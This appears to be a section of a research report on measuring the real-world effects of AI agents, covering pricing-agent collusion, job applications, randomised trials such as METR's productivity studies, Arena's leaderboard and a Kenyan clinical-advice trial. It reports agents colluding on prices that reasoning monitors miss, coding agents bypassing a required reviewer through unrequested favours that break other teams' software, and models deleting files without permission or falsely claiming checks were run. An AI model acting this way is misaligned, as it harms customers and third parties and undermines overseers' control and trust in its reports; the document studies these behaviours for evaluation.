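Two short-sighted agents set prices at about the competitive level. A brief that asks for long-term profit, which most businesses would consider sensible, can therefore be enough to raise prices when a competitor's agent has a similar brief. The effect mostly disappeared with five sellers, but it was largest with three, so adding a competitor doesn't always reduce it.

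Monitoring an agent's written reasoning for bad intentions may not reveal the problem. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and concluded that such monitoring cannot reliably detect collusion on its own. The model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

High prices do not prove collusion either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would respond if one of them cut its price. In a cartel, the others would punish the cut until it was no longer profitable. An evaluator can test this by forcing one agent to lower its price and watching the rest. Keppo and colleagues reply, in effect, that high prices hurt customers whatever process produced them. Harm to customers is the right standard for judging the arena, but the test still helps in choosing a remedy.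 Better agents might solve the problem if prices are high only because the current agents have not tried lower ones, but they might also enforce a cartel more effectively.

The evidence on prompts is encouraging. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Huang and colleagues warn more generally that such instructions are often insufficient, but none of the three prompts in their pricing experiment included an instruction not to collude. Adding this instruction takes little effort, though an evaluator should still check the prices.

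Customers' shopping agents won't necessarily protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which sellers and a shopping platform separately learned strategies that together exploited the agents' biases. No seller needed an agreement with the platform, and checking only a seller or only the platform could miss how their strategies combined.

### Applications that cancel out

Job applications show how agents can cancel out one another's work. In an invented example, 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, each person sends ten applications, and employers choose at random. Every job attracts 100 applications, and each applicant has about a 10% chance of at least one offer. If one applicant gets an agent that sends 50 good applications in the same time, her chance rises to about 39%. Once everyone has such an agent, every job attracts 500 applications and her chance falls back to about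 10%. Real employers don't choose at random, but however they choose, the agents create no new jobs and employers have five times as much to read.

A trace would show that the agent found suitable vacancies, told the truth and wrote well. Even a fair comparison between people with and without the agent could mislead an evaluator. While few people have it, users do get more job offers than non-users, but many of those offers would otherwise have gone to someone else.

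Employers may also lose information. When a tailored letter took an hour to write, sending one suggested that the applicant wanted the job. Suppose half of all applicants are serious, and 80% of serious applicants write a tailored letter, compared with 20% of the others. An employer who receives one can be 80% confident that the sender is serious. If agents write tailored letters for everybody, that confidence falls to 50%, the same as before opening the letter. This can happen even if the letters are better than ever and contain nothing false. The many plausible security reports that curl received had a similar effect, because a detailed report was no longer good evidence of careful work.

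Whether the labour market gets worse depends partly on what the letters used to measure. Employers lose a useful way to choose if the letters mostly reflected interest in the job, but if they mostly reflected polished writing, an agent may give a fairer chance to a good electrician who writes badly. An evaluator could test this by comparing how well letters predicted performance at work before and after agents became common. The effect also depends on what employers use instead, since work samples might improve their choices while personal recommendations could shut out people without connections.

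### Favours that bypass review

Agents can also cause harm by helping each other. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes two coding agents, Alice and Bob, who work on separate tasks in a shared project. Alice needs a change to a file that belongs to Bob. She is supposed to send the request to a reviewer, who checks that the change won't harm other teams, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob sees the request in a shared channel and makes the change himself. The access controls allow this because the file is his, but nobody has checked whether the change harms other teams.

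Choudhury and colleagues built FavorBench, a set of small software projects, to measure how often this happens. Across four models, agents did at least one such favour in 58.8% of runs. The figure was 95% on a test the researchers adapted from an existing one based on real software projects. The agents had no shared reward, and nobody had told them to help.

In FavorBench, the helper acted without a direct request in about half the cases, but in only 16% in the test based on real projects. This matters for compliance because Alice's trace shows that she ignored the instruction to go through the reviewer only if she asks Bob directly. If Bob volunteers, her trace shows no violation and his shows only permitted edits. The evaluator then has to read both traces, and know which task the edit was for, to see that the agents bypassed the review.

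Some tasks contained a trap: the obvious change would break an absent team's software. Favours on these tasks caused harm 43.7% of the time, although a safe change was always available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in at most 1.4% of its favours, while the rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75%. Since the traps were deliberate, these rates don't predict how often favours cause harm in ordinary projects.

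Choudhury and colleagues then tried different rules with one of the models, GPT-6-Luna.

| Change to the set-up | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 44.7% |
| Agents must send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% |
| Agents may edit only what their own task needs | 0% | No favours |
| No shared channel | 20% | 33.3% |

Telling agents where to send requests stopped them from asking each other for help, but helpers still volunteered. Limiting what a helper could edit stopped that help too, but left every blocked task unfinished. That might be acceptable if the reviewer will return in an hour, but not if they are away for a week.

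Feedback reduced the harm without stopping agents from doing favours. In a separate experiment with only trap tasks, agents learned after each task which of their changes had broken another team's software. The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, and the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from about 34% to 18%, even though agents did favours more often. This improvement depends on tests that can detect harm to people outside the conversation, and agents still harm other teams while they learn.

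### How far do simulated arenas predict real ones?

These experiments show that several kinds of collective harm are possible, but their rates depend on details that the researchers chose, including the wording of prompts. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), small differences between prompts substantially changed how far prices rose in the work of Fish and colleagues. In the pricing experiment by Huang and colleagues, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents also had a patient personality. Even if the last two prompts had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large between them about one time in six. To rely on such rates, an evaluator needs many more runs and several wordings of each brief.

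Many simulations also use identical agents. This makes the cause of a result easier to find, but it can exaggerate the harm, as the table of prices shows for sellers with different aims or data. Identical agents can still be realistic, because many businesses buy from the same few AI companies and may write similar briefs. Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. The evaluator should therefore copy the mix of agents in the real arena, including any people and older software, instead of assuming that variety will prevent harm.

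Lee and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a valid agent society needs agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and enough members and lasting interactions to produce complex behaviour. They think existing simulations have only some of these properties. The standard is useful for studying societies but too demanding as a general test of a simulated arena. A town with two petrol stations is a real market, and a simulation with two sellers may represent it better than a simulation with thousands of sellers.

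The payoffs may matter more than the number of agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated reserve refills fastest when it is half full, unlike a real battery, and they say it is an abstraction with limited direct application to physical systems. The public-goods game allows only two choices, but people who share a real resource can also negotiate or exclude someone who takes too much. A simulation without those options can show why an arena needs rules, but not how often people would create them unprompted.

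Comparisons with field data are scarce. Keppo and colleagues cite one relevant study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), of pricing software at German petrol stations. Profit margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted it. This partly fits the simulations, where a seller's pricing agent had less effect on prices when its rival used a different kind of algorithm. But the petrol stations used older software, so the study does not show that language models raise prices in real markets.

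Keppo and colleagues say that pricing by language models is too recent to have produced much public data. Some companies may already have the data needed to test the simulations. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Researchers would also need its competitors' prices and an estimate of what passengers would have paid without the AI.

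## How can a change in the arena be traced to the agent?

The simplest way to estimate the counterfactual is to use the arena as it was before the agent arrived, but this is usually a poor guide. Other things change too, as when the clinic started opening on Saturdays. People also often bring in an agent when things are going badly. Suppose a clinic's attendance drifts between 55% and 65% for no particular reason, and the manager buys a reminder agent after a month at 55%. Attendance will probably rise over the next few months even if the agent never sends a message. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

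Estimating an agent's effect from a before-and-after figure also takes a lot of interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have at least doubled the total effective output of the company's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. AI probably explains much of the increase because it is so large, but eightfold growth in code could correspond to a wide range of gains in research.

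### Randomising people or tasks

In the simplest trial, the evaluator flips a coin for each person to decide whether they get the agent. Apart from the agent, the two groups then differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the agent's average effect.

For the trial to work, the evaluator has to follow up both groups equally well and compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the agent. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the original problem, because people keen to use the agent may differ from everyone else. Suppose 40% of the people who are offered an agent use it, and the offer raises the whole group's average by 2 points. If the offer did nothing for the other 60%, the users gained 5 points on average. The trial also assumes that one person's agent doesn't affect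 anyone else's outcome, which is often false in a shared arena.

An evaluator can also randomise tasks, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR did in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so this is evidence about AI that assists people more than about agents working alone.

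The developers completed 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively, and the developers had expected a cut of 24%. After the trial, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Their mistake is understandable, because a person who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

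The trial avoided a common weakness by fixing the tasks before the coin flip. Becker and colleagues cite field studies that found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those figures by making code wordier or leading people to split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers with AI finished later but wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so an evaluator who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

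Randomisation balances groups only on average. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts. They took 34% longer on average before adjustment, and the 19% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for those forecasts. This adjustment is safe because the developers made the forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI. Adjusting for something that happened afterwards, such as how much code they wrote, could remove part of the effect or create a false one.

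The result applies to early-2025 tools in large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. The study measured the developers' time, including revisions after review, but not the reviewers' time, so even if the tools had clearly saved developers time, that would not have shown that the projects were better off.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who returned from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR warned in February 2026 that these figures were probably unreliable estimates of the true effect.

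Because developers had come to depend on AI, more of them declined to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

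The coin flip still made the submitted tasks comparable, but those tasks no longer represented the developers' work. If the average saving is 4% on submitted tasks and would be 90% on withheld ones, and one task in five is withheld, the average saving across all tasks is about 21%. Nobody knows how many tasks were withheld, so the example shows only how much a few of them could change the average.

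Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up because of how developers and tasks were selected. That is plausible, though poor time records could cause errors in either direction.

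The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% for tasks on which the developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them more. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speed-up, but 20% isn't an upper limit, because the withheld tasks may have been unlike anything in the data.

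METR could instead randomise developers, so that each uses AI for all tasks or for none. Participants would have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. In general, it is better to run the trial before people depend on the agent, while they will still accept a comparison group.

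### Speed and value

When a trial is impractical, an evaluator can ask people to estimate what would have happened without the agent. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, separately, how much AI changed the value of their work to themselves, their team or its leaders. The median estimate for speed was three times, while three different questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

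Speed can rise more than value because people take on work they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand and the rest of the week is unchanged, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks without AI. That counts as a 3.9-fold gain in speed, although the website may have been of little value to the academic.

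The value answers are closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but respondents were still guessing about a situation they had not experienced. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views. METR suggests that companies ask managers about the value their employees produce. A manager may have less reason to exaggerate, but usually won't know whether people outside the company are better off.

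### Random assignment in live sessions

The leaderboard company Arena randomly chooses a model for each session on its website, where people bring work ranging from software to financial analysis. That model is the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. According to Arena, its Agent Arena leaderboard drew on nearly 1.8 million sessions with 49 models by mid-August 2026. Users don't learn which model they have, so a model's reputation can't easily influence their verdicts, whereas the developers in METR's trials always knew whether they were using AI.

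For each signal of success, Arena estimates

effect of model *m* = E[*Y* if *m* runs the session] − the average of this quantity over all models,

where *Y* is the signal. Because the site assigns models at random, the sessions that model *m* actually ran can stand in for all sessions. Arena weights them to allow for unequal chances of assignment and to give recent sessions more influence.

As of November 2026, the headline score, called net improvement, is an equally weighted average of four signals, which Arena lists as follows:

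- **Task completion:** how often users confirm that a task is done.
- **Praise against complaint:** whether users' messages about a task contain more praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** how well the model gives users what they want without needing correction, and how well it responds when they do correct it.
- **Bash reliability:** how rarely the model causes an error when it uses the command line.

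Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that a poorly chosen signal can undo the benefit of randomisation. Until the end of September, the steerability signal covered only what happened after a user had corrected the model. Suppose one model makes mistakes in 50 of 100 tasks and fixes 40 of them when corrected, while another makes mistakes in five and fixes three. The first scores 80% and the second 60%, although the first leaves ten mistakes unresolved and the second leaves two. Random assignment makes the two models' full sets of sessions comparable, but not the subsets in which each model made mistakes. Arena now assesses every turn that it can judge. In October it made a similar change to the command-line signal, which had given no credit to models that made no errors.

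Arena also says the site may switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail. An evaluator should attribute such a session to the model the site first assigned. Otherwise, some of a model's worst sessions could be missing from its record.

The scores compare models with each other, not with working without an agent. A model's score can fall when a better one joins the leaderboard, even if its own performance hasn't changed. In a snapshot from autumn 2026, Arena gave Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting a score of +20.35% at a median cost of $6.17 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +13.72% at $0.75. Opus cost about eight times as much, but the scores don't show what the extra points are worth to a business.

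All four signals also come from the session, so they cover only the user and the user's computer. Someone who sent curl a credible but false security report might well have praised the agent that wrote it, and the maintainers who had to disprove it would not appear in the data. If every model produced such reports equally often, even a perfect measure of the maintainers' lost time would show no difference between models. An evaluator would need to compare projects that receive such reports with projects that don't.

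The same platform also measures conduct through its Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said or wanted, and false claims that work is finished. Arena compared 27 models on the index across 90,000 sessions in October 2026 and found that even the best ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed checks they had never made. Arena could therefore study how conduct relates to users' satisfaction, but the index provides no information about people outside the session.

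### How spillovers distort a trial

People outside the session matter most when they compete with the agent's users. In the earlier example of job applications, an applicant with an agent gained an advantage that disappeared once every applicant had an agent. Suppose researchers run a trial in which they give agents to a randomly chosen half of the job seekers in some areas, and to no one in similar areas. The figures are invented.

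| Group | Job seekers | Found work |
|---|---|---|
| Users, in areas with agents | 500 | 60% |
| Non-users, in areas with agents | 500 | 44% |
| Everyone in areas with agents | 1,000 | 52% |
| Everyone in areas without agents | 1,000 | 50% |

A researcher who looks only inside the areas with agents will find a gap of 16 percentage points. The coin flip was fair and the arithmetic is right, but the agent didn't raise users' chances by 16 points. The non-users did worse than they would have done without any agents around, so they are no longer a guide to the counterfactual. The areas without agents provide a better one:

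- The direct effect on users is 60 − 50 = +10 points.
- The spillover on non-users is 44 − 50 = −6 points.
- The gain to the whole area is 52 − 50 = +2 points.

The gap between users and non-users inside an area is the direct effect minus the spillover, or 10 − (−6) = 16 points. It therefore counts the harm to non-users as if it were a benefit to users. Users gained 50 jobs and non-users lost 30, for a net gain of 20, but multiplying the 16-point gap by 500 users would give a gain of 80.

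If a share *p* of job seekers has the agent, then

gain to the area = *p* × direct effect + (1 − *p*) × spillover.

Here that gives (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −6) = 2. Spillovers can also be good, in which case the simple trial understates the agent's benefit. If the users' agents also revealed new vacancies, and 56% of non-users found work, the gap between users and non-users would be only four points, while the area would gain eight.

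The direct effect in this example includes any harm that users do to one another, since they also compete with each other. Some statisticians use the same term for the gap inside an area, so readers should check which comparison the term refers to in each study. The effects may also change with the share of job seekers who have an agent, so results from areas where half of them have one don't show what would happen if all of them did.

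### Randomising areas and the share of users

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as areas, clinics or schools, to have the agent or not. If the evaluator measures everyone in each group, users or not, comparing the groups gives the gain to the arena directly. This comparison depends on the groups being separate. If users in one area also took jobs in a neighbouring area without agents, so that only 48% of people there found work, the gain would appear to be four points instead of two. Using large clusters that are far apart reduces this problem, but an evaluator can usually find fewer of them, which makes the result less certain.

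Giving the agent to everyone in some clusters and to nobody in others shows its total effect, but not how that effect depends on the share of people who have it. To learn this, an evaluator can first randomise the share of people in each cluster who will get the agent, then randomly choose who gets it.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design to study job counselling rather than AI in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. The French government had hired private agencies to give intensive counselling to graduates under 30 who had struggled to find work for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the five markets to offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers.

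The main results cover the 11,806 people in the follow-up survey who had not reported having a job when the study began. After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no counselling. Those offered counselling were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no counselling, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

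| Comparison | Invented agent | French counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Users or people offered help, minus others in the same areas | +16 | +2.5 |
| Those others, minus people in untouched areas | −6 | −2.1 |
| Users or people offered help, minus people in untouched areas | +10 | +0.4 |

Only 43% of this group took up the offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that participants became 3.6 points more likely to have a stable job than people in untouched areas. They assume that those who declined suffered the same 2.1-point loss as people who had received no offer. The average effect across the group is therefore (0.43 × 3.6) − (0.57 × 2.1), or about 0.4 points. Dividing the effect of an offer by the take-up rate would be wrong here, because people who declined were also affected.

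By these estimates, 36 more of every 1,000 participants had a stable job after eight months, but 48 fewer of the roughly 2,300 non-participants in the same areas had one. Crépon and colleagues caution against reading much into the net loss of 12, since the margin of error includes zero. But an evaluator who ignored displacement would have credited counselling with 57 extra jobs per 1,000 participants.

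The government had tied three quarters of the agencies' maximum fee to clients finding a job and keeping it for six months. The agencies could earn this money by getting their clients into work while adding few or no jobs overall. A company that pays for an AI agent by results could have the same problem if it counts only the results of the agent's users.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers found clear displacement among men but not among women, a difference they could not fully explain. They also could not show that displacement grew as the share of people offered counselling rose. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so offering counselling to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers offered it by less than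 ten points. The same problem would arise with an agent if researchers varied its use among one company's customers while most of those customers' competitors were customers of other companies.

Displacement was stronger where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations of social policy, reports a loss of 7.7 points among people without counselling in the most competitive job markets. An agent tested while employers are hiring freely might therefore seem harmless but displace people in a recession.

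### Switching the agent on and off

Some arenas can't be divided, such as a city with only one emergency dispatch system or a market with only one price for each product. The evaluator can then turn the agent on and off in randomly chosen periods. Ride-hailing companies use this kind of design, often called a switchback, to test changes that affect all the drivers and passengers in a city. It captures spillovers within the city because everyone experiences the same condition at once.

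The main assumption in switching an agent on and off to measure its effect is that each period's result depends only on whether the agent is on at the time. Suppose an appointment agent at a clinic shortens waits by three days in the week it runs and by one day in the following week, because of bookings it has already made. If the clinic left the agent on permanently, waits would be four days shorter. If the clinic instead runs it in alternate weeks, waits are three days shorter in the weeks with the agent and one day shorter in the weeks without it. The evaluator will compare the two and estimate an effect of two days, half the true figure.

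The clinic could run the agent in longer blocks of four weeks and ignore the first week of each, which would recover the full four days in this example. But a year contains only 13 such blocks, so a flu outbreak in one of them could noticeably change the result. The order of the blocks should also be random. If the agent always ran in the first half of the month, the evaluator might mistake the effect of payday for the agent's.

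Switching works best for fast, reversible effects, such as those on queues and delivery times. It can't show whether patients become healthier over several years, or whether staff lose skills because they rely on an agent. People may also behave differently if they know the agent will be gone next week. An evaluator who expects lasting changes should compare separate clusters instead.

### Comparing changes without randomisation

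Often, the organisation has already deployed the agent and won't withdraw it for a trial. If similar places didn't adopt it, the evaluator can compare how much each changed, a method called difference-in-differences. In the earlier example, attendance at a clinic rose from 60% to 70% after an agent began sending reminders. Suppose a similar clinic with no agent, which also started opening on Saturdays, went from 62% to 70% over the same period. The estimate is

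(70 − 60) − (70 − 62) = 2 points.

The two clinics must have been on parallel trends, meaning that without the agent, attendance at both would have changed by the same amount. They can start at different levels, because the calculation subtracts any fixed difference between them. Nobody can observe directly whether the trends would have been parallel, but the evaluator can check whether attendance at the two clinics changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

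The assumption is most doubtful when managers chose to deploy the agent for a reason connected to the outcome. A clinic that adopted it after an unusually bad month would probably have improved faster than its neighbour anyway. Enthusiastic managers may also make other improvements in the same year. Comparing many clinics with and without agents reduces the effect of a chance event at any one of them, but it won't help if the clinics with agents tend to be better run.

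Spillovers can also distort this estimate. If the clinic with the agent attracted its neighbour's most reliable patients, and the neighbour's attendance therefore rose only to 68%, the estimated effect would double to four points. For curl, a good comparison would be hard to find. Anyone can use AI tools to search open-source projects for flaws, so a similar project that had received no AI-written reports would probably differ from curl in other important ways. An evaluator could still compare projects that a scanner covered early with those it covered later, as long as the scanner's owners had not started with the projects that were changing fastest.

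### Estimating effects that take years

Even a well-designed trial may end long before the outcome that matters can be measured. A shop might want to know whether a support agent keeps customers for two years but have to decide after a month. Economists have developed a method for this, the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome, using older data that include both.

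Suppose the shop's past records show that the probability of still being a customer after two years is roughly

0.40 + 0.30 × (ordered again within a month) − 0.20 × (complained within a month),

where each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The shop then randomly assigns new customers to the agent or to its usual service. After a month, 50% of the agent's customers have ordered again, compared with 46% of the others, and 12% have complained, compared with 10%. The predicted effect on retention is (0.30 × 0.04) − (0.20 × 0.02) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. A prediction from repeat orders alone would have been 1.2 points, because it would have missed the harm from complaints.

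The method relies on a version of Prentice's condition, that the agent affects the later outcome only through the early measures taken together. This is more plausible with several measures than with one. But if the agent leaked customers' personal data and the customers didn't find out until the following year, none of the measures would reflect the leak. The relationship in the old records must also still hold for the customers in the trial. A repeat order may have been a sign of loyalty in those records, but it would mean less if the agent had obtained it by offering a large discount.

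The French experiment shows how such a prediction could go wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that earlier records had shown that 80% of people with a stable job after eight months still had one after 20 months, compared with 50% of everyone else. The measured 2.5-point gap at eight months would then give a predicted gap of 0.75 points at 20 months. In the actual experiment, the advantage over others in the same areas had disappeared by 12 months and did not return. Counselling seems mainly to have helped people find work sooner, while the others caught up.

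An evaluator can guard against this by keeping a small comparison group without the agent after the main trial ends. The shop could decide after a month using the index, then check the index's prediction against actual retention two years later. If the agent's model or brief changes in the meantime, the check will apply to the mix of versions those customers used.

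## What have trials found when they measured both behaviour and outcomes?

Few trials have measured both what an AI system did and what happened to the people it was supposed to help. Most of the good ones test tools that advise a clinician, a reviewer or a radiologist, who then makes the decision, so they are indirect evidence about agents that act alone. But because researchers can record how people respond to the advice, these trials can show at which step between the advice and the outcome a benefit disappears.

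### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, see the patients, often without a senior colleague to consult. The network's AI Consult tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the officers' notes during each visit. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. The officers were free to ignore it.

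*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of the tool in 16 of the clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed results for 9,347.

The tool was instructed to give advice that fitted Kenya's national treatment guidelines. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the tool and rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly). They considered 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

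The officers followed this advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't write down, but the officers as a group probably disregarded a lot of sound advice.

The officers' notes still improved. The doctors rated notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. If half the notes written without the tool met a given standard, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 63% of those written with it did.

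However, officers could easily improve a note without changing the patient's care, by copying the tool's suggestions into the record. Officers' prescribing did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial also found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the fever comparison, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement.

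The clinics may have saved a little money. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. However, Agweyu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the four cents does not include the cost of installing and maintaining the system.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. This measure mixes behaviour with outcomes, since an inappropriate prescription is a fault in the care whether or not it harms the patient. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and the panel of doctors decided which cases counted as failures.

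Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures show slightly more treatment failures with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure are 23% lower. The University of Birmingham's press release gave only the raw percentages, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both said that the difference was not statistically significant, but readers of the press release might think the tool had done slightly worse, while readers of the news report might think it had probably helped.

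Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, for example because their patients are sicker, this imbalance can hide a benefit of the tool.

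| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with the tool because half the patients in its group come from clinic A, compared with a quarter of the patients in the other group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic before combining the results.

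In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The model also allows for differences between officers, so a few officers with unusually many failures could have contributed to the reversal. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, because it is based on comparisons between more similar patients.

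The estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes 1 (no effect), though most of it lies below 1. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large harm is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. A trial with the same statistical power and allowance for clustering would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect a 23% reduction in the odds of failure. They say that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

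We should also expect a small effect because the tool prevents a treatment failure only when several uncertain steps all succeed. Suppose better decisions could prevent half of all treatment failures, the tool catches 60% of the relevant mistakes, and officers correct half of the mistakes it catches. Failures would then fall by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 17. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, points out that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better decisions may hardly change how many recover.

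Contact between the groups may have hidden some of the benefit, because officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned. The trial also began four days after Penda finished an earlier study of the same tool. Any officers in the comparison group who had used it then may have kept the better habits they learned from it.

### What the earlier study would have led people to believe

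That study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it.

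These gains depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, treatment errors were only about 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Managers then coached the officers, appointed a champion at each clinic, and showed officers how they compared with colleagues in dealing with red alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved was 35% to 40% at the start. It fell to 20% among officers with the tool but stayed at about 40% among the others, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts. A later trial added no incentives to use the advice, which may partly explain why officers in that trial often disregarded it.

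Korom and colleagues calculated that using the tool for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors a year. These figures do not show how many more patients would recover. The later trial estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 visits, which would be 2,000 fewer a year across the same 400,000 visits, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. Even 5,200 is less than a fifth of the number of treatment errors that the tool was calculated to prevent.

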